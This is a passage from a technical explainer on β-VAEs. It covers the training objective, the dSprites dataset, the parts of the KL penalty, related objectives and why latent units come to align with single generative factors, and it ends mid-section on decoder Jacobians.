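# Disentanglement in β-VAEs and whether it makes latent units attend to different input features

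## Variational autoencoders, generative factors and input features

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a machine-learning model with two neural networks. The encoder compresses each item of data, typically an image, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the item from that code. Training needs no labels. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model. Later researchers wanted codes in which each number tracks one recognisable property of the image, such as an object's position or size. They call such codes disentangled, and the β-VAE, a variant with one extra setting, is a well-known attempt to obtain them.

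A disentangled code appeals to people who want to interpret a network, because each number has a meaning that a person can name. Numbers with different meanings may still depend on the same parts of the image, and explaining why requires describing the model in some detail.

### From image to code and back

Kingma and Welling assume that a random process generates each image. The process first draws a vector $z$ from a fixed distribution, the prior $p(z)$, and then draws an image $x$ from a distribution $p(x|z)$ that depends on $z$. Only the image is observable. In the usual set-up, the coordinates of $z$ are independent under the prior, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate of $z$ is a latent unit. Models for simple images have few latent units, often ten.

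The decoder supplies $p(x|z)$. If the pixels are either black or white, it outputs for each pixel $i$ a probability $y_i$ that the pixel is white. The log-probability of the real image is then

$$\log p(x|z)=\sum_i \big[x_i\log y_i+(1-x_i)\log(1-y_i)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one. A white pixel that had a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 the same pixel contributes about −2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

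The encoder works in reverse, estimating which codes could have produced a given image. The exact answer, $p(z|x)$, requires an integral over every possible code, which can't be computed when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder therefore outputs an approximation, $q(z|x)$, made up of a separate Gaussian for each latent unit. For a given image, unit $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, so the image is encoded as a distribution over codes rather than a single code.

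During training the decoder receives a random sample from that cloud. This created a technical difficulty, since the usual way of estimating gradients through a random draw is too noisy to be practical. Kingma and Welling got round it with what they call the reparameterization trick: they write the sample as

$$z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\,\epsilon_j,\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

All the randomness now comes from $\epsilon_j$, which does not depend on the network, and the sample can be differentiated with respect to $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and a noise value of −0.4, the sample is $1 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.8$. In their experiments, one sample per image was enough as long as each training step used a batch of about 100 images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that people usually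 discard the noise after training and use the vector of means as the representation.

### The objective and its penalty

Ideally one would adjust both networks to maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the real images. The same intractable integral stands in the way. Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that can never exceed $\log p(x)$, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

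$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The gap between $\mathcal L$ and $\log p(x)$ is the error of the encoder's approximation, measured as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $q(z|x)$ to the true $p(z|x)$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

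The first term of the ELBO rewards good reconstruction. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the encoder's cloud for an image moves away from the prior. Because both are Gaussian, the penalty has a closed form, and for one latent unit it is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big).$$

Suppose that for some image the encoder outputs $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, its natural logarithm is −1.386, and the penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.818 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Moving the mean away from zero adds 0.5 nats, and halving the standard deviation adds 0.318. The penalty for a whole code is the sum of the penalties for its units.

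The penalty is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. A unit that has these values for every image has collapsed, meaning its sample is pure noise and carries no information about the image. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compares each latent unit to a noisy communication channel. To transmit anything about the image, a unit needs means that differ from image to image or a standard deviation below 1, and either raises the penalty. Averaged over the dataset, the penalty is an upper bound on how much information is transmitted. Keeping a unit active therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) changed this balance by multiplying the KL penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1.

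### dSprites: images with known factors

Judging whether a code has captured an image's properties requires knowing what those properties are, and photographs do not come with a list of them. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a dataset of 737,280 images that records the settings a program used to draw each one. Each image shows one white shape on a black background, measures 64 by 64 pixels and contains no noise.

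| Generative factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Shape | square, ellipse, heart |
| Scale | 6 steps, from 0.5 to 1 |
| Orientation | 40 steps, from 0 to 2π |
| Horizontal position | 32 steps |
| Vertical position | 32 steps |

Every combination occurs exactly once, for a total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (Matthey and colleagues list colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white.) A generative factor is a property that was varied to produce the data. The VAE never receives the factor values in training. Researchers use them only afterwards, to check what the latent units learned to represent.

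An input feature is one component of the raw input, which for an image means one pixel, although "feature" often means a learned concept in machine learning. A dSprites image has 4,096 input features but only five factors that vary. Moving the shape one step to the right changes one factor and many pixels. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) report in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* that the shape covers 2 to 7 per cent of the image on average, depending on scale, which is roughly 80 to 290 white pixels. All the information an encoder can extract about the five factors comes from those pixels and their surroundings.

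Burgess and colleagues define a disentangled representation as one in which single latent units are sensitive to changes in single generative factors and relatively invariant to changes in the others. For example, an early VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on these shapes had ten latent units and a β of 4. One unit's mean followed horizontal position and hardly changed with anything else. Another unit followed vertical position, another followed scale, and two followed rotation. The remaining five had collapsed. Higgins and colleagues called the result good but not perfect. They did not count shape among the factors because they left discrete properties for later work.

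This definition is common but not the only one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, observed that no formal definition was widely accepted, and *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) still reported no universal consensus. Much of the disagreement concerns statistical independence. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) requires the probability density of the data to split into a product of independent parts, with a distinct latent unit for each part. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) instead requires each learned component to depend only on its own source factors. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) found no agreement on whether latent units should be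 independent of one another. The wording in Burgess and colleagues is convenient here because it concerns only how units respond to factors, so the units of a disentangled code may or may not be independent.

### Three ways for latent units to be separate

Two latent units are **statistically independent** if, across the whole dataset, knowing the value of one doesn't help in guessing the other. One can check this without knowing any generative factor, but the result depends on whether one checks the sampled codes or their means. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models of several types, including β-VAEs, and found that stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated but the means, which people use in practice, more correlated. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), states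 the second finding more cautiously, saying that correlation among the means does not necessarily fall.

Burgess and colleagues call a representation disentangled when each latent unit corresponds to one generative factor. Independence between the units does not guarantee this. Suppose two independent factors $a$ and $b$ each have a standard Gaussian distribution, and the two latent units are $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The units are also independent standard Gaussians, but changing either factor alone changes both units.

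Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. This holds for evenly spread variables as well as for the Gaussian, which looks the same from every angle. Since the original and mixed factors generate identical data, no method can determine from the data alone which set is "right". Success in practice must therefore come from some further bias in the model and the dataset.

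Units that each encode a single factor can still be dependent on one another. The two rotation units in the model of Higgins and colleagues seemed to encode the cosine and the sine of the angle. Each responds to only one factor, as the definition requires, but they are strongly dependent because knowing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine. Dependence can also come from the data. If someone deleted images from dSprites until large shapes appeared mostly on the left, a unit for scale and a unit for horizontal position would become correlated even if each encoded its own factor perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, argue that such dependence is normal because the factors behind real data are rarely independent. dSprites is unusual in that it contains every combination of factor values exactly once,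 which makes its factors independent.

**Reliance on different pixels.** The mean of a latent unit is a function of all 4,096 pixels, but it may depend heavily on some and barely at all on others. Two units are separate in this third sense if they depend heavily on different pixels. Units can be separate in this sense but not in the other two. For example, an encoder could have one unit that counts the white pixels in the left half of the image and another that counts those in the right half. These units share no pixels, but both respond to scale and horizontal position, and they are strongly dependent because moving a shape from left to right lowers the first count and raises the second. Conversely, one unit could track position and another scale while both relied on the outline of the shape.

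In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) describe latent units as "paying attention" to parts of an image. A unit attends to a pixel if the unit's mean depends on that pixel, as measured by attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a chosen output. The phrase does not refer to the attention layers used in transformers. Their encoder for dSprites consists of four convolutional layers and three linear ones.

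If training makes latent units more independent and ties each more closely to one factor, do the units also come to depend on different pixels? This matters to Crabbé and van der Schaar because it affects whether a person could work out which factor a unit stands for from a map of the pixels the unit depends on. The formulas above don't guarantee that a person could, since no term in the objective concerns which pixels the encoder uses. The KL penalty does have at least some bearing on independence, because the prior has independent coordinates, and β-VAEs often end up with roughly one factor per unit.

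## What β changes in the training objective

A β-VAE differs from an ordinary VAE only in its objective, where β multiplies the KL penalty:

$$\mathcal L_\beta=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

When β is 1, the objective is the ELBO. When β is greater than 1, the objective subtracts more of the KL term, which is never negative, so it remains a lower bound on $\log p(x)$ but a looser one. A β-VAE therefore models the images somewhat less accurately, but its code stays closer to the prior.

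### From a limit to a price

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, derive the objective from a constrained problem. They look for the best reconstruction that keeps the KL penalty below a limit ε:

$$\max\ \mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)<\varepsilon.$$

The same problem appears in the 2016 precursor, where Higgins and colleagues motivated it with some neuroscience theories that the visual system reduces redundancy in its signals and picks out statistically independent components. A standard Gaussian prior seemed to impose both constraints, since staying close to it limits how much information the code can carry, and its coordinates are independent.

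The usual way to handle such a limit is to move it into the objective with a multiplier, in this case β:

$$\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,\Big(D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\varepsilon\Big).$$

The term βε doesn't depend on the networks' weights, so dropping it gives $\mathcal L_\beta$ without affecting training. In practice, people choose β rather than ε, and that choice determines the size of the penalty.

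An appendix to the 2017 paper shows that β is the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction term rises as ε increases. The reconstruction term and the penalty are both in nats. With β = 4, adding a nat to the penalty improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 4 nats. Under the ordinary ELBO, where β = 1, the gain only has to exceed 1 nat.

A higher price never leads to a larger penalty at the optimum. Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, prove this with calculus, but a shorter argument also works. Let the best model at $\beta_1$ have reconstruction term $R_1$ and penalty $K_1$, and let the best model at a larger $\beta_2$ have $R_2$ and $K_2$. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own price:

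$$R_1-\beta_1K_1\ \ge\ R_2-\beta_1K_2,\qquad R_2-\beta_2K_2\ \ge\ R_1-\beta_2K_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(K_1-K_2)\ge 0$, so $K_2$ is no larger than $K_1$. The first inequality then implies that $R_2$ is no larger than $R_1$, so reconstruction can't improve. Sikka and colleagues also prove that the ELBO of the trained model peaks at β = 1. These results assume the best possible weights, which a real training run may not reach.

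### An example with a linear decoder

A linear model is simple enough to solve by hand, and it makes clear how the price determines what the code contains. Suppose the data are Gaussian and vary along several perpendicular directions in pixel space, with variance $s$ along a given direction. One latent unit handles each direction, and the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ². (A programmer who uses the plain sum of squared errors as the reconstruction loss has set σ² to 0.5, perhaps without realising it.)

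Let $t$ be an image's position along one direction. The encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $wt$ and variance $v$, and the decoder multiplies the sampled code by $u$. Up to a constant, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[(1-uw)^2 s+u^2v\Big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(w^2s+v-1-\ln v\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v=\beta\sigma^2/(u^2+\beta\sigma^2)$, which is the one-dimensional case of a formula in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023). The same step for $w$ and $u$ gives $w=u/(u^2+\beta\sigma^2)$ and $u^2=s-\beta\sigma^2$. The last equation has a solution only if $s$ is at least $\beta\sigma^2$. If $s$ is smaller, the best choice is $u=w=0$ and $v=1$, and the unit collapses. Otherwise $v=\beta\sigma^2/s$, and the KL penalty for the unit comes to

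$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{s}{\beta\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

The table applies this to three directions with variances 9, 4 and 1, taking σ² = 0.5.

| β | Nats for s = 9 | Nats for s = 4 | Nats for s = 1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Encoding information about a direction initially raises the log-probability by $s/\sigma^2$ nats per nat of information, which is 18, 8 and 2 for the three directions. Once a unit carries $r$ nats, this rate is multiplied by $e^{-2r}$. At the optimum, each unit in use carries enough information to bring the rate down to β. At β = 4 the code omits the third direction, because its initial rate of 2 is already below β. At β = 10 it also omits the second, and at β = 20 it omits all three. The squared error along every encoded direction is βσ²,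 whatever its variance, while an omitted direction contributes its whole variance.

Which units stay active therefore depends only on how much of the pixel variation each direction accounts for, not on whether a person would recognise the direction as a meaningful property. Higgins and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in neural networks, where raising β could make the model lose some factors, particularly those that change the pixels only slightly.

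Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, prove that a direction also collapses once βσ² reaches its variance in a linear model whose encoder noise is fixed at the width of the prior. They attribute collapse to the part of the penalty that acts on the means ($w^2s$ in the formula above), so it doesn't require a learnable encoder variance.

Suppose the linear model encodes two-pixel images, and the two directions of variation are the sum and the difference of the pixels' brightness. The unit for the sum weights both pixels equally, and so does the unit for the difference, apart from the sign. Raising β shrinks each unit's weights, eventually to zero, but never changes their ratio. The units are independent and each follows one direction of variation, yet until their weights reach zero, both depend equally on the same two pixels. A neural network may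 behave differently, but the example shows that pressure from β does not by itself assign units to different pixels.

### Why β = 4 can mean different things

In the linear example, the threshold depends on β and σ² only through their product. A β of 4 with σ² = 0.5 keeps the same directions as a β of 2 with σ² = 1, or as an ordinary VAE with σ² = 2. Wang and Ziyin, who also observe this, prefer to adjust σ² because it is part of the assumed model of the data, whereas β has an "obscure meaning in the Bayesian framework". A later section describes how the effect of β changes again if the model learns σ² during training.

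The effect of a given β also depends on the pixel scale and on how the code computes the reconstruction loss. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every variance by 65,025, so if σ² stays the same, β has to grow by the same factor to produce an equivalent model. Some programs average the reconstruction loss over pixels, although the formula sums it. A dSprites image has 4,096 pixels, so averaging this loss without scaling the KL penalty to match turns a nominal β of 1 into an effective β of 4,096.

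Even with consistent conventions, each nat of latent information usually improves reconstruction more for an image with more pixels, because knowing where an object is helps to predict more pixels. Higgins and colleagues therefore propose a normalised value, βM/N, where M is the number of latent units and N is the number of input values. The table gives this value for the settings in their paper.

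| Dataset | β | Decoder | N | M | βM/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | 4 | Bernoulli | 4,096 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 3D chairs | 5 | Bernoulli | 4,096 | 32 | 0.039 |
| 3D faces | 20 | Bernoulli | 4,096 | 32 | 0.156 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 250 | Gaussian | 12,288 | 32 | 0.651 |

The normalised values still differ by a factor of more than 60, partly because the formula ignores decoder noise and how strongly each factor affects the pixels. A Bernoulli decoder, which outputs a probability for each pixel, has no separate σ² to correct for. Burgess and colleagues used a β of 150 for a simple dataset of a blurred spot in varying positions. Comparing β values makes sense within one set-up, where everything else stays the same. A β of 4 in one paper may apply as much pressure as a β of 20 in another, or even more.

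### What the penalty contains

Up to this point the KL penalty has served as a measure of information, but it is only an upper bound. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split its average over the dataset into three parts. The split uses the aggregated posterior $q(z)$, the distribution of codes that results from picking an image at random and sampling a code for it. Because the prior treats each unit separately, one can write

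$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\sum_j\log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)},$$

where the added densities cancel. Averaging over images and sampled codes gives

$$\mathbb E_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\|p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big).$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ is how much a sampled code reveals about which image it came from. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of images, which for dSprites is about 13.5 nats.

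The middle term is the total correlation, which measures dependence between the units and is zero when they are independent. For two Gaussian units with a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.51 nats.

The last term compares each unit's distribution across the dataset with the prior. A unit whose samples are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 adds 0.81 nats, even if it is independent of the others.

Since β multiplies the whole penalty, it increases the weight on all three terms. A larger β favours independence because it penalises total correlation more heavily. Chen and colleagues argue that the total correlation term is the reason β-VAEs disentangle at all, and complain that earlier work had not made clear why the penalty should have that effect.

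Higgins and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that the penalty encourages units to be independent given the image. But the encoder already outputs a separate Gaussian for each unit, so the units are independent given the image at every value of β. Sikka and colleagues add that one wouldn't expect independent causes to have this kind of independence. Such causes usually become dependent once the data are known. For example, if a pixel's brightness is the sum of two independent causes plus noise, then for a given brightness, a high value of one cause makes a low value of the other more likely.

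In the linear example, total correlation is zero because the units are independent. The samples of each surviving unit also have variance $w^2s+v=1$ across the dataset, so the whole penalty is mutual information for every β. Raising β therefore removes information without making the units more independent. Real images are not Gaussian and neural networks are not linear, so in practice all three parts of the penalty can be positive. Experiments are needed to determine how much of β's effect comes from each part.

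### Objectives that treat the parts differently

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, see the extra penalty on mutual information as the drawback of the β-VAE. It blurs the reconstructions, and if β is high enough the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors. They therefore expected disentanglement to be best at some intermediate β above 1. Their remedy, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary ELBO and subtracts only the total correlation, with a weight γ:

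$$\mathcal L_{\text{Factor}}=\text{ELBO}-\gamma\,D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Chen and colleagues independently developed β-TCVAE, which gives each of the three parts its own weight, then sets the weight to β for the total correlation and to 1 for mutual information and the per-unit term. The ELBO already contains the total correlation once, so β-TCVAE has the same objective as FactorVAE when γ = β − 1. For example, β = 6 in β-TCVAE corresponds to γ = 5 in FactorVAE. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on mutual information and saw no significant change in performance.

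The two methods estimate the total correlation differently. It is hard to estimate because calculating $q(z)$ for even one code requires averaging the encoder's density over the entire dataset. Averaging over a small random batch usually gives far too low a value, because nearly all of the density comes from the image that produced the code, and that image is unlikely to be in the batch. Chen and colleagues always include that image and reweight the sum to account for it. Their estimate is still biased, but it requires no additional network.

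Kim and Mnih train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. They make the shuffled codes by permuting the values of each latent unit separately across a batch, so that each unit keeps its own distribution but no longer depends on the others. If the discriminator gives every code a 0.5 probability of being real, the estimated total correlation is zero. If it gives a real code a probability of 0.8, that code contributes ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 nats, to the average used as the estimate.

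Kim and Mnih point out that low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. Total correlation is zero even when every unit has collapsed, so the penalty only makes sense alongside a reconstruction term that keeps information in the code. Like the β-VAE penalty, it acts on sampled codes, so the means can still be correlated.

Burgess and colleagues went in another direction. Their method leaves the three parts together but fixes how large the total should be, with an objective that penalises any departure from a target C:

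$$\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\gamma\,\big|D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|.$$

They set γ to 1,000, high enough to keep the actual penalty close to the target C. For dSprites they raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and for CelebA to 50. This brings back the limit ε from the original constrained problem as a target that rises during training. They wanted the code to be narrow early on, while the units were taking shape, and wide by the end, so that reconstructions could include more detail.

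In the linear example, as C rises from zero, the first 0.41 nats all go to the direction with variance 9. After that, the direction with variance 4 becomes equally worthwhile, and the two share the increase until the third joins them at 1.79 nats. A target of 1.10 nats gives the same model as a β of 4, but the user sets the number of nats directly and the effective β adjusts to match.

The target applies to the whole penalty, which can be much larger than the mutual information it includes. With the plain white dSprites shapes, a penalty of 25 nats can include at most 13.5 nats of mutual information, so at least 11.5 nats must be total correlation or per-unit mismatch with the prior. Setting a capacity this way therefore doesn't guarantee independent units.

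### β as a control on overlap

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders* that β mainly controls how much the codes of different images overlap. They doubt that independence is the right way to think about β.

They start by rewriting the objective. For a Gaussian prior and encoder, they prove that training with $\mathcal L_\beta$ is equivalent, once one stretches the code by a factor of $\sqrt\beta$ and ignores a constant, to maximising

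$$\text{ELBO}+(\beta-1)\sum_j\ln\sigma_j,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the encoder's standard deviation for unit $j$. (They write the second term with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which amounts to the same thing when each unit has its own variance.) An ordinary VAE has no such term. With β = 4, doubling the standard deviation of one unit earns a bonus of 3 × ln 2, or 2.08 nats. A high β thus rewards noisy codes, and each image occupies a larger region of the code space.

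In the linear example, the overlap between codes grows quickly as β increases. At β = 1, two images that differ by one standard deviation along the direction with variance 9 have mean codes 4.1 encoder standard deviations apart, so the decoder can nearly always distinguish them. The distance falls to 1.9 at β = 4 and 0.9 at β = 10, where a code sampled from one image could easily have come from the other. The overall variance of the codes stays at 1 for every β.

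Too little or too much overlap makes the code hard to interpret. With too little, the code can work as a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes are unrelated. With too much, a code hardly identifies its image. Mathieu and colleagues use this to explain why raising β helps only up to a point. For the usual Gaussian encoder, overlap and mutual information change together, so this account agrees with the interpretation of β as a penalty on information. The two can change independently in more flexible encoders, such as one that mixes a tiny region around the mean with random draws from the prior.

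The overlap reading conflicts with a common description of β. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a β above 1 pushes the aggregated posterior to match the prior, and so pushes the units towards independence. Mathieu and colleagues trained models with a prior of four separate Gaussian clusters and found that too large a β made the match worse. Each image's code is a single Gaussian, and once these codes are wide enough to merge, they can't reproduce four clusters. A standard Gaussian prior doesn't have this problem, because fully collapsed units match it exactly.

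Mathieu and colleagues also argue that more overlap doesn't favor any particular set of axes. With a standard Gaussian prior, rotating the whole code and undoing the rotation in the decoder leaves the objective unchanged. However, the proof allows the encoder's noise to be correlated between units after the rotation, which the encoders in most β-VAEs can't produce.

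## Why latent units can line up with single factors

A β-VAE's standard Gaussian prior has no preferred axes. If the codes follow this prior, their units are independent and stay independent under any rotation, so independence can't explain why one unit tracks horizontal position and another tracks scale.

A rotation can nevertheless entangle a disentangled code. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, imagine a model of faces with one unit each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After one rotation, the first unit holds 0.75 × head angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length, and the other two hold similar mixtures. The code contains as much information as before, but no unit has a meaning a person could name.

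### What the data cannot settle

The same problem underlies Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which proves that images alone can't identify the true factors.

1. Suppose that independent factors $z$ generate the images through some decoder, and that a method has found a code with one unit per factor.
2. Choose a function $f$ that mixes the factors, so that every coordinate of $\hat z=f(z)$ depends on every factor, while $\hat z$ keeps exactly the distribution of $z$.
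3. Build a second generator that draws $\hat z$, applies the inverse of $f$ to get $z$, and then uses the original decoder. It produces the same images with the same frequencies.
4. The method sees only images, so it returns the same code for both generators. If the code is disentangled for the first, it is entangled for the second.

A rotation by 30 degrees is the simplest case. Let $z_1$ stand for horizontal position and $z_2$ for scale, both standard Gaussian, and define

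$$\hat z_1=0.87\,z_1-0.5\,z_2,\qquad \hat z_2=0.5\,z_1+0.87\,z_2.$$

In the second generator, raising $\hat z_1$ by 1 while $\hat z_2$ stays fixed moves the shape by 0.87 and shrinks it by 0.5. If the factors aren't Gaussian, one can convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the results, and convert back.

Collecting more images doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution of images. The theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every possible generator, but a given method could still succeed on a given dataset. In their later commentary, Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't account for any structure that real generators may have, and that some models may naturally recover the true factors. For that to happen, the model must be biased toward one set of axes, and the factors of the dataset must lie along them.

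*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies decoders for binary data in which each output depends on a single weighted sum of the latent units. Under some regularity conditions, as the number of outputs grows, any two such decoders that fit the data equally well become the same up to a rotation of the latent space, even if the model also learns its prior. In these models, a preference for particular axes would have to come from something other than fit to the data.

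### Noise that can't tilt

In a β-VAE, this alignment comes from the encoder, which maps each input to a cloud of possible latent values. Rotating the latent space leaves the ELBO unchanged only if these clouds can rotate too. The usual encoder's clouds can't, because its noise is independent across units. With two units, for example, each cloud is an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the units' axes. Rolínek and colleagues assume that people chose this form because it is easy to compute, which explains the words "by accident" in their title.

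Suppose the exact distribution of codes for some image has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one unit and 0.5 in the other, because the image depends much more sharply on the first. The encoder can reproduce this distribution, so the ELBO equals $\log p(x)$. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, $\log p(x)$ stays the same, but the exact distribution becomes a tilted ellipse. The encoder can only produce upright ones, and the closest of these has a standard deviation of 0.14 in both units and a KL divergence of 0.96 nats from the exact distribution. The ELBO for that image is therefore 0.96 nats lower, and training favours the original orientation.

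If the exact variances are $a$ and $b$, the loss from a 45-degree rotation is

$$\ln\frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{ab}}\ \text{nats}.$$

With standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.25, the ellipse has the same area as before, but the loss is only 0.025 nats. If the standard deviations are equal, the ellipse is a circle and the loss is zero, so nothing determines the direction of the axes.

Kumar and Poole (2020) give the general version in *On Implicit Regularization in $\beta$-VAEs*. With a standard Gaussian prior and independent noise in each latent unit, a rotation changes the objective unless it only mixes units with equal noise variances, reorders units or flips their signs. They checked this on 4,000 two-dimensional points from a small model in which one latent direction had twice the effect of the other. They trained many VAEs for different lengths of time and measured the angle between the learned axes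 and the true ones. With independent noise, the runs with the highest ELBO all learned the same axes.

This uniqueness holds only at the optimum. Kumar and Poole say real training runs may stop at worse solutions, so uniqueness doesn't contradict the large experiment in which Locatello and colleagues got different disentanglement scores from different random seeds.

### Which factors enter the code first

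Burgess and colleagues had proposed the core of this explanation without a proof. They hypothesized that a β-VAE finds latent components that contribute differently to reconstruction, and that these components often coincide with the generative factors. Under a very high β, the model encodes only what improves reconstruction most, as in the linear example. For dSprites this is position, because the real image becomes extremely improbable under the model if the reconstructed shape is even a few pixels out of place. With more capacity, the model also encodes scale once a nat of information about scale improves reconstruction more than another nat about position. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) explains that position comes first because moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it.

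Burgess and colleagues give two reasons why the new factor would get its own unit. First, a new unit lets the model arrange the new codes smoothly without disturbing the existing ones. They acknowledge that this alone wouldn't stop the axes from rotating. Second, the noise is independent in each unit. The factors need different amounts of precision, and the encoder can only set precision separately for each unit.

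In one experiment, researchers trained two models on images of a blurred spot on a black background, with only the spot's horizontal and vertical position varying. The model trained at β = 1 spread these two factors over four latent units, while the one trained at β = 150 used two. In the β = 1 model, a small step in one unit usually moved the spot a little, but in places the spot jumped, and reconstructions near the jumps sometimes contained two spots.

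Burgess and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between clouds, which makes the loss lowest when similar images have neighbouring codes. At β = 1 the clouds are small enough for the code to consist of separate fragments. The experiment compares only two models, with widely separated values of β. The change from four units to two shows that the code became less redundant, but not that the units align with the right axes.

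A second experiment tested the order in which factors become worth encoding. A simplified generator received the true dSprites factors, each with its own adjustable noise, while the total KL penalty rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, all the information was split equally between horizontal and vertical position. Scale was also encoded from about 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. The result supports the claim about order, but it can't show that an encoder would separate the factors, because the generator received them already separated.

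The equal shares are also awkward for the hypothesis, because if both position factors contribute equally to reconstruction, there is no obvious reason for the axes to be horizontal and vertical rather than diagonal. One possible explanation is that positions in dSprites are spread evenly, whereas the codes follow a Gaussian. If each unit matches its position factor percentile by percentile, the decoder has to move the shape further for the same change in code near the middle of an axis than near the ends. For a code of (0, 1), a small step in the first unit moves the shape about 1.65 times as far as the same step in the second. The ideal noise variances of the two units therefore differ for almost every image, even though they are equal on average, and this favours horizontal and vertical axes over rotated ones.

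### Orthogonal columns in the decoder

The decoder Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the output pixels with respect to the latent units. Column $j$ lists how much each pixel changes for a small step in unit $j$. Two columns are orthogonal if their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero, which can happen even when both units change exactly the same pixels.

Rolínek and colleagues argue that the encoder's noise pushes these columns towards orthogonality. They assume what they call the polarised regime, in which every unit is either active, with very little noise, or collapsed and ignored by the decoder. The squared reconstruction error then splits into an error from the means and an error from the noise. If $c_j$ is column $j$ and the decoder is roughly linear across the cloud, the noise error is

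$$\sum_j \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2.$$

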